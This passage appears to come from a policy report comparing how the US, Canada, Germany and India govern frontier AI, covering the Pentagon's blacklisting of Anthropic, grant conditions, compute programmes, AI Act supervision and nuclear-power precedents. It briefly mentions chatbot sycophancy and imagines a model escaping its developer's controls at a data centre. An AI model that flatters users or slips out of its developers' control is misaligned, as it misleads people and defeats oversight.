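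In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

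Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label in American law intended mainly for foreign saboteurs. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

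Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March, along with an instruction to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems within 180 days. The designation rested on two statutes that have to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic had to sue in both San Francisco and Washington.

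#### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". Lin also struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

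The ruling could not affect the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A week later the under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The law before Lin defines a supply-chain risk by what "an adversary" may do to a military system, while the 2018 act covers any person who may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the 2018 definition also implied hostile intent, but the majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges read "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or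 controlling something, for any motive, and so looked only at what Anthropic did. CCIA is an industry group that supported Anthropic in the case.

Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and ruining a military operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, in direct conflict with Lin. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception and that the majority had treated an openly negotiated contract term as a form of sabotage.

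The dissent seems more persuasive on the statute. A supplier that openly refuses a use gives the buyer a reason to go elsewhere, and if the Pentagon was worried about sudden shutdowns, it could have bought another model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the hearing in May. A designation ends the purchase and also binds the Pentagon's other contractors. The majority's best argument is that judges know less than the Pentagon about what can go wrong in a war, and that contractors might build a restricted model into systems the military cannot easily replace.

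On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, both rulings stand. Civilian agencies may use Claude and contractors may deal with Anthropic on unrelated work, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems.

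### California as a buyer

California, by contrast, uses its purchasing rules to encourage AI safeguards. State guidelines from 2024 require suppliers to disclose generative AI in their bids, and the department buying the product must assess its risks before signing a contract. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told officials to develop certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He also told the state's information-security chief to review federal supply-chain designations independently, so that California could keep buying from a company the Pentagon had excluded.

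These rules apply only to products the state buys, and they deal more with harm to Californians who use public services than with catastrophic risk. California could add a question about dangerous capabilities without new constitutional authority. Purchasing is also among the state powers safest from preemption, because President Trump's December 2025 order excluded state governments' own purchasing from the proposal it requested from Congress.

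### Conditions on federal grants

The same order tried to use federal broadband money against state AI laws. Congress created the $42.45 billion BEAD programme in 2021 to extend broadband to places without it. In 2025 the Commerce Department rewrote the programme's rules to favour cheaper technologies, which left a surplus after construction costs. POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications* puts these "non-deployment funds" at over $20 billion. States had expected to spend them on related work such as digital training. The December order told the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the surplus, as far as federal law allows.

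The Supreme Court set out the test for such conditions in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), where it upheld a law withholding 5 percent of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Federal spending must serve the general welfare, and states must know the condition when they accept the money. The condition must relate to the purpose of the programme and must not require states to violate the Constitution. The Court added that strong enough financial pressure could amount to compulsion. It first found such compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, because the threatened Medicaid funds made up over a tenth of the average state's budget. The sum threatened in *Dole* was less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget.

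Broadband clearly serves the general welfare, and the Constitution does not forbid a state from repealing its AI law. The condition would probably also survive the coercion test. California's entire original BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, while the state's yearly budget is above $300 billion.

Notice is a much bigger problem. The 2021 statute does not mention AI, and the states joined the programme years before anyone proposed this condition. The condition's link to the programme's purpose is also thin. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* notes that the order directs the NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws undermine BEAD-funded networks, apparently to meet the requirement for such a link. But it is hard to see how a safety framework published by OpenAI could delay the laying of fibre cable in rural areas.

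The condition may fail before a court reaches the *Dole* test, because the power to attach conditions to federal money belongs to Congress, and an agency can add only those that a statute allows. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) told the NTIA in March that Congress had deliberately given states flexibility over the funds and that the agency could not limit their use. The administration's lawyers could answer that the statute gives the NTIA some discretion over further uses of the money, but a state would still have a strong case.

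No state has yet needed to bring one. The NTIA was due to publish its guidance on the surplus in March 2026, but on 6 March it postponed the guidance, saying it needed more time to review comments, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. By September it had approved every state's main construction plan, but Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* still listed the use of the surplus as an open question. California was therefore in the same position as states without an AI law, which were also waiting for a decision on the surplus.

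The threat did little to slow frontier-safety legislation. Illinois passed SB 315 a few months after the order, even though its share of the money was at risk. The uncertainty may have discouraged bills in other states that never reached a vote. Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground* reports that the head of the NTIA has also threatened to withhold BEAD funds from states with laws on net neutrality or affordable broadband.

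### The spending power in Canada, Germany and India

Canada's federal government has more legal freedom than the US government to attach conditions to its grants. Courts have inferred a federal "spending power", which the constitution does not mention, from Parliament's authority over taxation and federal property. Under the Canada Health Act of 1984, Ottawa reduces its payments to provinces that let doctors charge patients extra for insured care, although the provinces run the hospitals. In 1991 the Supreme Court of Canada held that withholding federal money from a provincial programme does not amount to regulating it. Canadian judges have not adopted anything like the American coercion test.

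Ottawa could therefore offer the provinces money for power lines on condition that large data centres report their training runs to a federal office. The limits are political. Quebec has long objected to conditional grants in its areas of jurisdiction and usually demands the money without conditions. Quebec and Alberta also require by law that their municipalities and many other public bodies get provincial approval before signing agreements with the federal government. Either province could stop Ottawa from paying one of its cities to attach safety conditions to a building permit.

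In Germany, the Basic Law allows federal grants to the Länder only for listed purposes, such as major investments. The federation had to amend it in 2019 before it could help pay for computers in schools. India's national government is much less restricted, because Article 282 of its constitution allows grants for any public purpose. In 2024 it withheld over 2,000 crore rupees (about $230 million) in education funds from Tamil Nadu, which had declined to join a national school scheme. It could likewise withhold funds from a state that refused to share data-centre records with a national AI regulator.

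### Public computing programmes

A government that owns or pays for the processors has more direct control than these arrangements offer. It knows who is using them and can end a training run by closing an account. Canada, India and Germany all have public compute programmes, mainly to help domestic companies and researchers who cannot afford American cloud services.

| | Public money | Capacity | What still depends on subnational governments |
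|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada: compute strategy** | C$2 billion over five years from 2024 | A new public supercomputer, plus support for private data centres and small companies | Provincial power and municipal permits for new sites |
| **Canada: TELUS project** | None committed by May 2026 | No figure in the federal announcement | Electricity under British Columbia's rules; municipal permits |
| **India: IndiaAI Mission** | About 10,372 crore rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years | Over 38,000 processors | State land and, for most sites, state distribution companies |
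| **Germany: JUPITER supercomputer** | About €500 million | Roughly 24,000 processors | A quarter of the cost, from North Rhine-Westphalia |
| **EU gigafactories** | €20 billion fund in the first plan | About 100,000 processors each | Municipal plans and Land permits for any German site |

Canada's strategy reserves up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. One of the first awards, C$240 million, went to the model developer Cohere for capacity at a new Canadian data centre that the American company CoreWeave would run. The 2025 federal budget set aside another C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, most of it from money the government had already planned to spend.

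Ottawa also wants private companies to build much larger sites. After a call for proposals in January and February 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) announced in May that it was working with the telecoms company TELUS on a large AI data centre in British Columbia. Agreements under this initiative are non-binding memoranda. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the project would keep data, intellectual property and economic advantage in Canada. The announcement contains no condition about testing the models trained there. The national government can promote the site, but if TELUS relied on the public grid, British Columbia's cap would limit it to 145 megawatts.

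India rents processors from private data-centre companies and offers them to start-ups, universities and public bodies for about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour, well below the market price. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, received 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 processors to train a large language model for Indian languages. Because the companies mostly use existing sites, the national government did not have to negotiate with a state over each one. An expansion that needed new buildings would depend on states such as Maharashtra for land and connections.

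The EU paid half the cost of JUPITER, at a research centre in Jülich near Cologne, and the federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. The Land therefore has a say as a funder as well as through its permits. The gigafactories would be several times larger. The EU first proposed four or five of them in 2025 and has since enlarged the plan. Several German companies and Länder have competed to host one, and private investors are expected to provide most of the money. A site near Frankfurt would face a long wait for a grid connection.

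The conditions governments have announced for these programmes mostly concern who may use the machines, where the data stays and who owns the facility. They include no general duty to test models for dangerous capabilities. This is a missed opportunity, because a national AI regulator could gain experience, and learn a good deal about Sarvam and Cohere, by requiring large users of these systems to declare their training runs and submit the resulting models for testing. The opportunity is modest for now, because the regulator would learn very little about OpenAI. A single frontier run can take up to 100,000 processors, while India divides about 38,000 among many users.

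### How much influence a customer has

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the designation threatened far more revenue. Anthropic estimated, in evidence the government did not rebut, that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the pressure therefore came from the purchases that other companies would have to stop making. Few governments have a network of contractors large enough to threaten a frontier developer in this way, and California does not.

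Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite that pressure, and the government found it hard to do without the company. In April, with the dispute in court, White House officials discussed cooperation on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it. A developer with few rivals and mostly private customers can afford to refuse a government contract. But Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the Pentagon's terms may have worked better on companies that cared less about their restrictions or wanted the business more.

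If the September ruling stands, federal purchasing could make developers more cautious about limiting what their models do. A company that sells to the military might be excluded because of a use restriction, even one written for safety reasons and stated openly. Congress could prevent this by amending the 2018 act to require hostile intent. State legislatures could not, because they have no authority over federal procurement.

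Contracts are more useful for getting access to models. Canada's privacy commissioners had no contract to withhold when OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers, by contrast, tested each new Claude model before approving it for use, without Anthropic's supervision. A civilian buyer could ask for the same access and share its test results with a national regulator. But the tests would cover only the model on sale, and a developer could still train a more dangerous one and use it internally.

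## Who administers the rules and how governments coordinate

In Germany, Articles 83 to 87 of the Basic Law determine whether the officials who apply a safety rule work for the federation or for the Länder.

Article 83 makes the Länder responsible for carrying out federal laws unless the constitution provides otherwise. Under Article 84 they choose the offices and procedures, and the federal government may generally check only whether they apply the law correctly. Article 85 covers a shorter list of subjects, such as nuclear safety, on which the Länder act for the federation and must follow its instructions. Articles 86 and 87 deal with the federation's own offices. The most useful clause for a new technology is Article 87(3), which lets the federation create a central agency by ordinary statute for any subject on which it may legislate.

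Germany's federal and Land offices may not normally make decisions jointly, a principle known as the ban on mixed administration. In 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against job centres that the federal employment agency ran together with local authorities, partly because citizens could not tell which government was responsible for a decision. Parliament had to amend the constitution in 2010 to keep the centres.

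### Germany's AI Act law: the Länder ask for less work

The AI Act required each EU country to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany missed the deadline. The previous parliament received a bill but never passed it, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, and the cabinet adopted a new one in February 2026.

The Länder used the delay to argue for less responsibility. In October 2025 their chamber, the Bundesrat, asked that the EU or the federation enforce the act, even for AI inside products such as medical devices. The Bundesregierung (2026), Germany's federal government, declined. Its bill made the Federal Network Agency the main authority but left the Länder two large areas, AI in products they already inspect and AI used by their own public bodies.

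In March 2026 the Bundesrat objected that this would split supervision among many offices in a field with too few specialists. It cited tax software, which one Land often writes and all sixteen then use, so up to sixteen authorities could assess the same program and disagree. The Bundesrat wanted one assessment to count everywhere, and it wanted each Land to be able to transfer its supervision to the Network Agency by treaty.

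In its reply, the Bundesregierung (2026) argued that one inspector should examine both a product and its AI component, because nobody can judge the component's risk separately from the machine around it. For public bodies, it had serious constitutional doubts about a federal agency supervising Land offices. The Network Agency could advise those offices, but the ban on mixed administration meant it could not decide for them.

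The constitutional argument is strong for public bodies but doesn't explain the choice on products. The federation could probably have used Article 87(3) of the Basic Law to assign product inspection to a federal agency, and the AI Act lets a country name an authority other than the usual product inspector. The government preferred to keep companies with inspectors they already knew.

The two sides also argued about money. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) put the yearly cost at about €33.1 million for the Länder and municipalities and €15.9 million for the federation. It estimated the Länder's one-off costs at only €28,000, which the Bundesrat called unrealistic. The government answered that under Article 104a each level pays for its own tasks. Money and staff probably also explain why the Bundesrat wants to keep data protection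 supervision with the Länder but tried to give AI supervision away, since the Länder already have data protection offices but would have to recruit AI inspectors.

The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026 with changes that included an optional committee of federal and Land authorities and a first review within 18 months (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). The Bundesrat's digital committee still urged members to demand a fundamental revision (Bundesrat, *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse*, 2026). On 10 July the full Bundesrat (2026) decided against demanding one. It could have delayed the law, but the Bundestag could have overridden an objection.

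The law took effect on 29 July. The final text, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), contains neither the treaty option nor the rule on shared tax software. The table shows who now supervises what in Germany, including what the European Commission supervises under EU law.

| What | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| **Most AI systems** | Federal Network Agency |
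| **AI in regulated products, such as machines and medical devices** | Existing product inspectors, mostly in the Länder |
| **AI used directly in banking and insurance** | Mainly the federal financial regulator, BaFin |
| **High-risk AI for police, borders, courts and elections** | An independent three-member chamber inside the Network Agency |
| **AI used by Land and municipal bodies** | Authorities that each Land names |
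| **AI used by media companies for journalism or advertising** | Land media authorities |
| **General-purpose models, and most systems their developers build on them** | The European Commission's AI Office |

The government planned 43 posts for this work at the Network Agency, about ten of them in support roles. The agency also hears disputes over grid connections, so one German regulator now deals with both data centres' electricity and AI products. The AI law does not link the two responsibilities.

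### Why frontier models bypass the Länder

Germany's law applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, but not to the general-purpose models they run on. If a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients and runs on an OpenAI model, a German authority supervises the software and the AI Office in Brussels supervises the model.

The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since July, moved more work to Brussels. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. This responsibility covers ChatGPT and also AI built into very large online platforms, with exceptions for regulated products, policing, borders, courts and some financial uses.

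The duties on model developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not test models, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Christoph notes that the Commission's evaluations can cover source code. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to provide information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

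The European Commission says it will usually start with "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions with developers that it has held since 2025. These may get results faster than formal proceedings, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Commission is being strict.

German authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model. They can also ask for help if they cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because its developer withholds information about the model. A Land inspector who finds that a medical device gives dangerous advice therefore has to go through the Commission to reach the model's developer. This means the dispute in the Bundesrat matters a good deal for hospitals and police forces, but has very little effect on whether anyone tests the next frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons.

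### Canada: a regulator for chatbots and privacy

Canada's federal government wants a single new regulator, the Canadian Digital Safety Commission, to oversee privacy in the private sector and apply a new Safe Social Media Act. According to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026), the commission could issue binding orders and penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue. The minister, Evan Solomon, has spoken of "billions of dollars in fines", but penalties could reach that level only for companies with revenue well above C$30 billion.

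In *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026), the campaigner Wyatt Tessari L'Allié says the effect of Bill C-34, the June bill on chatbot companies, depends heavily on how the government works out the details. In the same report, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants Ottawa to do more about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

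This plan covers frontier risks only in part. A developer might breach the duty to act responsibly if its chatbot helped a user grow a pathogen. But if a developer trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research, there would be no chatbot for the law to cover. Neither the bill's stated duty nor the regulator's proposed mandate requires developers to report training runs or submit models for testing before release.

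Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* criticises Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 for relying on voluntary compliance by private companies, with no clear authority to oversee them. Canada's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, does research but cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

Even with the new commission, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta would keep their own privacy laws and commissioners, so another investigation like the one into OpenAI could still end with different findings on consent.

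### India: national bodies without a statute

India's information-technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines propose an AI Governance Group of national ministries, regulators and advisory bodies to coordinate policy, and a committee of technical and policy experts to advise the group. The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, would do research and testing through a network of universities and other partners. The ministry also wants a national database of AI incidents.

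The guidelines are not law, so no company has to give the institute a model or report an incident to the database, and no official can fine a company for ignoring the guidelines. Existing statutes on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime do bind companies, but none was written to control what a developer may train. The ministry can make some further rules under these statutes, as it did in February 2026 when it required labels on AI-generated images, video and audio.

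India's states have little part in the new structure. The governance group's proposed members are national bodies, and the guidelines mostly treat the states as partners in spreading the use of AI. Yet states run most public hospitals and schools, and their police investigate most crimes committed with AI. Some states began before the national government did. In 2020, Tamil Nadu adopted a policy on safe and ethical AI for its own departments.

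Leaving the states out does little harm to India's oversight of frontier AI, because the institute needs access to foreign developers' models and no state can provide that. The institute's lack of legal power is a much bigger problem. India's Parliament could grant it that power, but the government has chosen not to ask Parliament to do so.

### The United States: one government tests, others sue

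In the United States, a federal agency tests frontier AI models, but the frontier-safety laws are made by the states. The agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

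CAISI has no regulatory powers of its own, and Congress allowed its predecessor at most $10 million in 2024. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a process for the government to see certain frontier models before release, mainly to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Just Security calls the process "ostensibly voluntary". Developers may not feel free to refuse, because they have seen the government use export controls and supply-chain designations against Anthropic.

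State attorneys general are in the opposite position. California's Attorney General leads a department of more than 4,500 people and can sue a developer for breaking SB 53, but the department has no laboratory for testing frontier models. If a developer promised in its safety framework to test carefully for cyberattack skills but tested poorly, the Attorney General would need outside experts or a whistleblower to find out.

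SB 53 already connects the state and federal governments in some ways. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. State officials may pass these summaries and incident reports to the federal government after considering trade secrets and national security. The office may also accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. No federal law yet requires CAISI to share information with the state. If one required it to share test results, an attorney general could compare them with a company's published promises.

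### Four ways to join levels of government

Germany's conference of digital ministers, founded in 2024, brings together the Land ministers and their federal counterpart. Whittington and colleagues point out that it cannot make binding decisions. Its members can share experience, but they could not settle the dispute over the tax software.

The Länder can bind themselves more firmly by treaty. Since 2023 a joint authority in Halle has licensed online gambling for all sixteen. The federal government had not decided by April 2026 whether the Länder could do the same for AI inspections, but it regarded this as mainly a matter of their own constitutional law. A joint office of the Länder would not breach the ban on mixed administration, since no federal agency would take part.

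Canada's plan for a cooperative securities regulator, which the Supreme Court approved in 2018, was more ambitious. Parliament and the participating provinces would have delegated their powers to a single authority under a council of ministers. But Quebec and Alberta, which had long opposed a national regulator, never joined. The participating governments missed several launch dates and in 2021 closed the office that was preparing the new authority.

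Canadian companies can raise money across the country because most provinces accept a decision by the securities regulator in a company's home province. This "passport" arrangement resembles the mutual recognition that the Bundesrat wanted for AI. It works for securities partly because thirteen provincial and territorial regulators already existed and had experienced staff.

India's Goods and Services Tax Council has the best record of the four. A constitutional amendment created it in 2016 to agree on a tax that the Union and the states both collect. A decision needs three quarters of the weighted votes. The Union has one third of them and the states together have two thirds, so nothing can pass without the Union. If all 31 state-level members vote, the Union needs the support of 20, so any 12 can block a decision.

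The council usually decides by consensus and did not hold its first formal vote until December 2019, on lottery taxes. In 2022 India's Supreme Court held that the council's recommendations do not bind Parliament or the state legislatures. Governments have largely followed them anyway, because a state that left the common system would disrupt its own businesses and revenue. In September 2025 the council agreed to reduce the number of main tax rates to two. States have no comparable revenue at stake in AI safety, so they would have much less reason to stay in a similar council for AI.

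Many American statutes use a fourth method, in which a state may run a federal programme if it meets federal standards. Under the workplace-safety law of 1970, for example, 21 states and Puerto Rico inspect private employers themselves. Their rules must be at least as effective as the federal ones, and the federal government pays up to half the cost. If a state falls short, the federal agency can take the work back. It began to do so in Arizona in 2022 but stopped the next year after the state made changes. States volunteer for these programmes, so they do not conflict with the ban in *Printz* on ordering state officers to apply federal law.

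| | Can it bind a government that disagrees? | Expert teams an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|
| **German digital ministers' conference** | No | Up to one per government |
| **Canadian cooperative regulator** | Only governments that joined | One |
| **Indian GST Council** | Not in law, but members usually comply | One, if the council shared a testing office |
| **State-run US federal programmes** | Yes, because federal officials can take over | One per participating state, plus a federal one |

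### A regulator that handles secrets

State-run programmes would suit frontier AI badly. They make sense for workplaces because there are millions to inspect and a local inspector can reach them quickly. But there are only about five leading frontier developers, and the few people who can test their models can earn far more working for those developers. If Germany divided the Network Agency's 43 posts among the Länder, each would get fewer than three.

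The need for secrecy is another reason to use a single office. A good test report might explain how to get a model to help design a pathogen or break into a power grid, so the report itself would be dangerous. A regulator might also hold details of how a developer protects its models from theft. Every additional office with a copy gives hackers another target, and state public-records laws differ in what they let officials withhold.

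Canada's cooperative design comes closest to what oversight requires because it would give one expert staff both federal and provincial powers. But it depends on provinces choosing to join, and a developer could train in a province that stayed out. If the courts accept a narrow law on frontier AI, Parliament would do better to create a national testing office under its own powers and invite the provinces to cooperate with it. The US Congress and India's Parliament could create such an office with less legal risk. In the EU, the AI Office already has this role.

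States and provinces would still need some of the information. An American law from 2002 offers a model. It lets companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security confidential details about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which the department can share with state officials and which are exempt from state public-records laws. An AI regulator could similarly warn a governor that a model had escaped its developer's controls at a data centre in the state, without sending the full test report. In return, the state could supply permit files and electricity records. A council of ministers could agree on the terms of this exchange, but it should have no part in ordering a halt to a training run, because such an order may have to take effect within hours.

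Relying on one office is risky because, if the national government cut that office's budget or told it to go easy on a favoured company, nobody else would have the skills to notice. The American arrangement is untidy but gives some protection, because a state attorney general can sue over a broken safety promise without federal permission. Congress could keep that protection by centralising the tests and leaving the states free to enforce their own disclosure laws.

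## How the four federations divided control of nuclear power

Canada, the United States, Germany and India all put nuclear safety under national control in the two decades after the Second World War. They did so because there were few sites, few experts and many dangerous secrets, and the reasons for a single AI testing office today are similar. But a reactor also needs land, inspectors and customers for its electricity, and provinces, states and Länder kept some control over these. Several used that control to stop reactors that the national government was willing to allow.

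### The United States: safety is federal, cost is not

Until 1954 the US government had a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own reactors under a federal licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues. Section 2021 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the NRC to keep authority over building and running reactors, enriching uranium, and importing or exporting nuclear material. The NRC may hand over regulation of less dangerous materials, such as the radioactive sources that hospitals use, to any state with an adequate and compatible programme. About 40 states have signed such agreements. In an emergency the NRC can suspend an agreement without a hearing if the state has failed to act.

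The act leaves states free to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", so the legality of a state law can depend on the reason for it. In 1976 California barred its energy commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven method of permanently disposing of high-level waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that the federal act displaced the state law.

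The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let California's law stand in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice White, writing for seven justices, held that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, so a state moratorium on nuclear construction based on safety would be invalid even if it contradicted no particular federal rule. But states had regulated electric utilities for decades, and Congress had left them to decide whether they needed more power, what kind of plant should supply it and what customers should pay. The NRC's power to license reactors did not let it make a utility build one.

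California's economic argument was that reactors kept their spent fuel in pools designed for short stays, and without permanent disposal the pools would eventually fill up. The reactors might then have to shut down, leaving customers with unpredictable costs. A committee of the state legislature had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The law also left federal officials to judge whether a disposal method was safe. That year, Californians rejected a ballot measure that would have had the state make that judgement.

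The utilities suspected that California was really worried about radiation, but the justices declined to investigate its motives. Justice White observed that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. An inquiry would also have been pointless, because a state could still stop all new plants by refusing each one on economic grounds. Congress could take that power away if states abused it.

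Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, would have let a state refuse reactors out of fear of a meltdown. In his view, the NRC decides how companies build and run nuclear plants, but each state decides whether to have any. He objected that White's approach made states ignore nuclear power's special risks when choosing between it and other sources. Blackmun's division seems more sensible, but it has never been the law.

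#### When judges look for a hidden motive

Virginia banned uranium mining in the early 1980s, soon after the country's largest deposit was discovered there. The federal government regulates uranium on private land only once the ore has left the ground. The NRC then regulates milling, which extracts the usable uranium, and the storage of the radioactive waste that milling leaves behind. A mining company argued that Virginia had banned mining to prevent milling and storage, which the state had no power to regulate for radiation safety.

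The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining by six votes to three in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but no single rationale won a majority. Justice Gorsuch and two others thought judges should normally look at what a state did, not why. They warned that inquiries into motive would drag legislators into court and encourage them to hide their reasons. Justice Ginsburg and two others found the motive irrelevant in this case because Congress had left mining on private land to the states, but they declined to endorse Gorsuch's broader warnings.

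Chief Justice Roberts and two other dissenters argued that a state may not use its power over one activity to control another that Congress has reserved for the federal government. Roberts's opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, cites a dispute over a planned nuclear waste storage site in Utah. The state restricted the county's ability to provide services such as policing and fire protection, and removed the company's shareholders' limited liability. A federal appeals court struck down those laws in 2004. In 2013 another appeals court struck down Vermont laws aimed at closing the state's only reactor, after recordings showed legislators looking for other words for "safety".

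Hammond (2019), in *Opinion Analysis*, concludes that *Virginia Uranium* left unclear how much a state's purpose matters. A state that stops something the NRC regulates is still safest giving an economic reason, provided the record supports it.

### Canada: works for the general advantage of the country

Section 92(10)(c) of Canada's constitution lets Parliament bring a local work under federal authority, without the province's consent, by declaring it to be for the general advantage of Canada. Parliament has used this power more than 400 times, mostly for local railways, but rarely since the 1960s.

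Parliament's declaration on nuclear power, in section 18 of the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Energy Act* (1985), covers all works built to produce or use nuclear energy, to research it, or to refine nuclear substances. A new reactor therefore comes under federal authority without being named in a statute. According to MLT Aikins' *Canada's nuclear regulatory framework*, the main safety statute contains its own declaration, and federal authority also rests on the "peace, order, and good government" power because nuclear technology did not exist in 1867.

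In *Ontario Hydro v. Ontario (Labour Relations Board)*, the Supreme Court of Canada (1993) ruled by four votes to three that federal labour law applied to staff at Ontario Hydro's nuclear reactors. The case arose when a union sought to represent professional staff at the provincial power company, including people who worked at the reactors. Ontario's labour board applied provincial law, but a group of employees who opposed the union argued that the federal labour code covered nuclear staff. The majority reasoned that federal authority over a declared work includes authority over the people who run it. The dissenters accepted federal control of nuclear safety but did not think it required control of labour relations.

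Ottawa then gave much of this authority back. The Government of Canada's *Ontario Hydro Nuclear Facilities Exclusion from Part I* (1998) returned labour relations at the plants to Ontario law, and a companion regulation did the same for most workplace-safety rules. Courts have also limited a declaration's effect on outside contractors. Goldblatt Partners' *Divisional Court upholds Board decision on federal / provincial jurisdiction* (2019) describes a ruling that provincial labour law still applied to a construction contractor at a declared nuclear clean-up project.

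A declaration lets the federal government regulate a reactor but does not oblige a province to build or keep one. In 2011 the federal nuclear regulator renewed the licence of Gentilly-2, Quebec's only working reactor, for five years. Quebec closed it at the end of 2012 because provincially owned Hydro-Québec estimated that refurbishing it would cost C$4.3 billion.

#### Could Parliament declare data centres?

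Parliament could do the same for AI, for example by declaring every data centre above a certain computing capacity to be a work for the general advantage of Canada. Federal law could then govern those sites directly and override conflicting municipal plans or provincial permits. The declaration would also give Parliament a firmer basis for regulating training runs in Canada than the criminal-law and trade arguments do, because courts have generally let Parliament decide which works qualify.

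The power covers only physical works, however. A declaration could apply to a training site in Quebec, but not to a model that an American company trained in Texas and offers in Toronto. Parliament would need another source of authority to regulate imported models, which include nearly all the frontier models that Canadians use.

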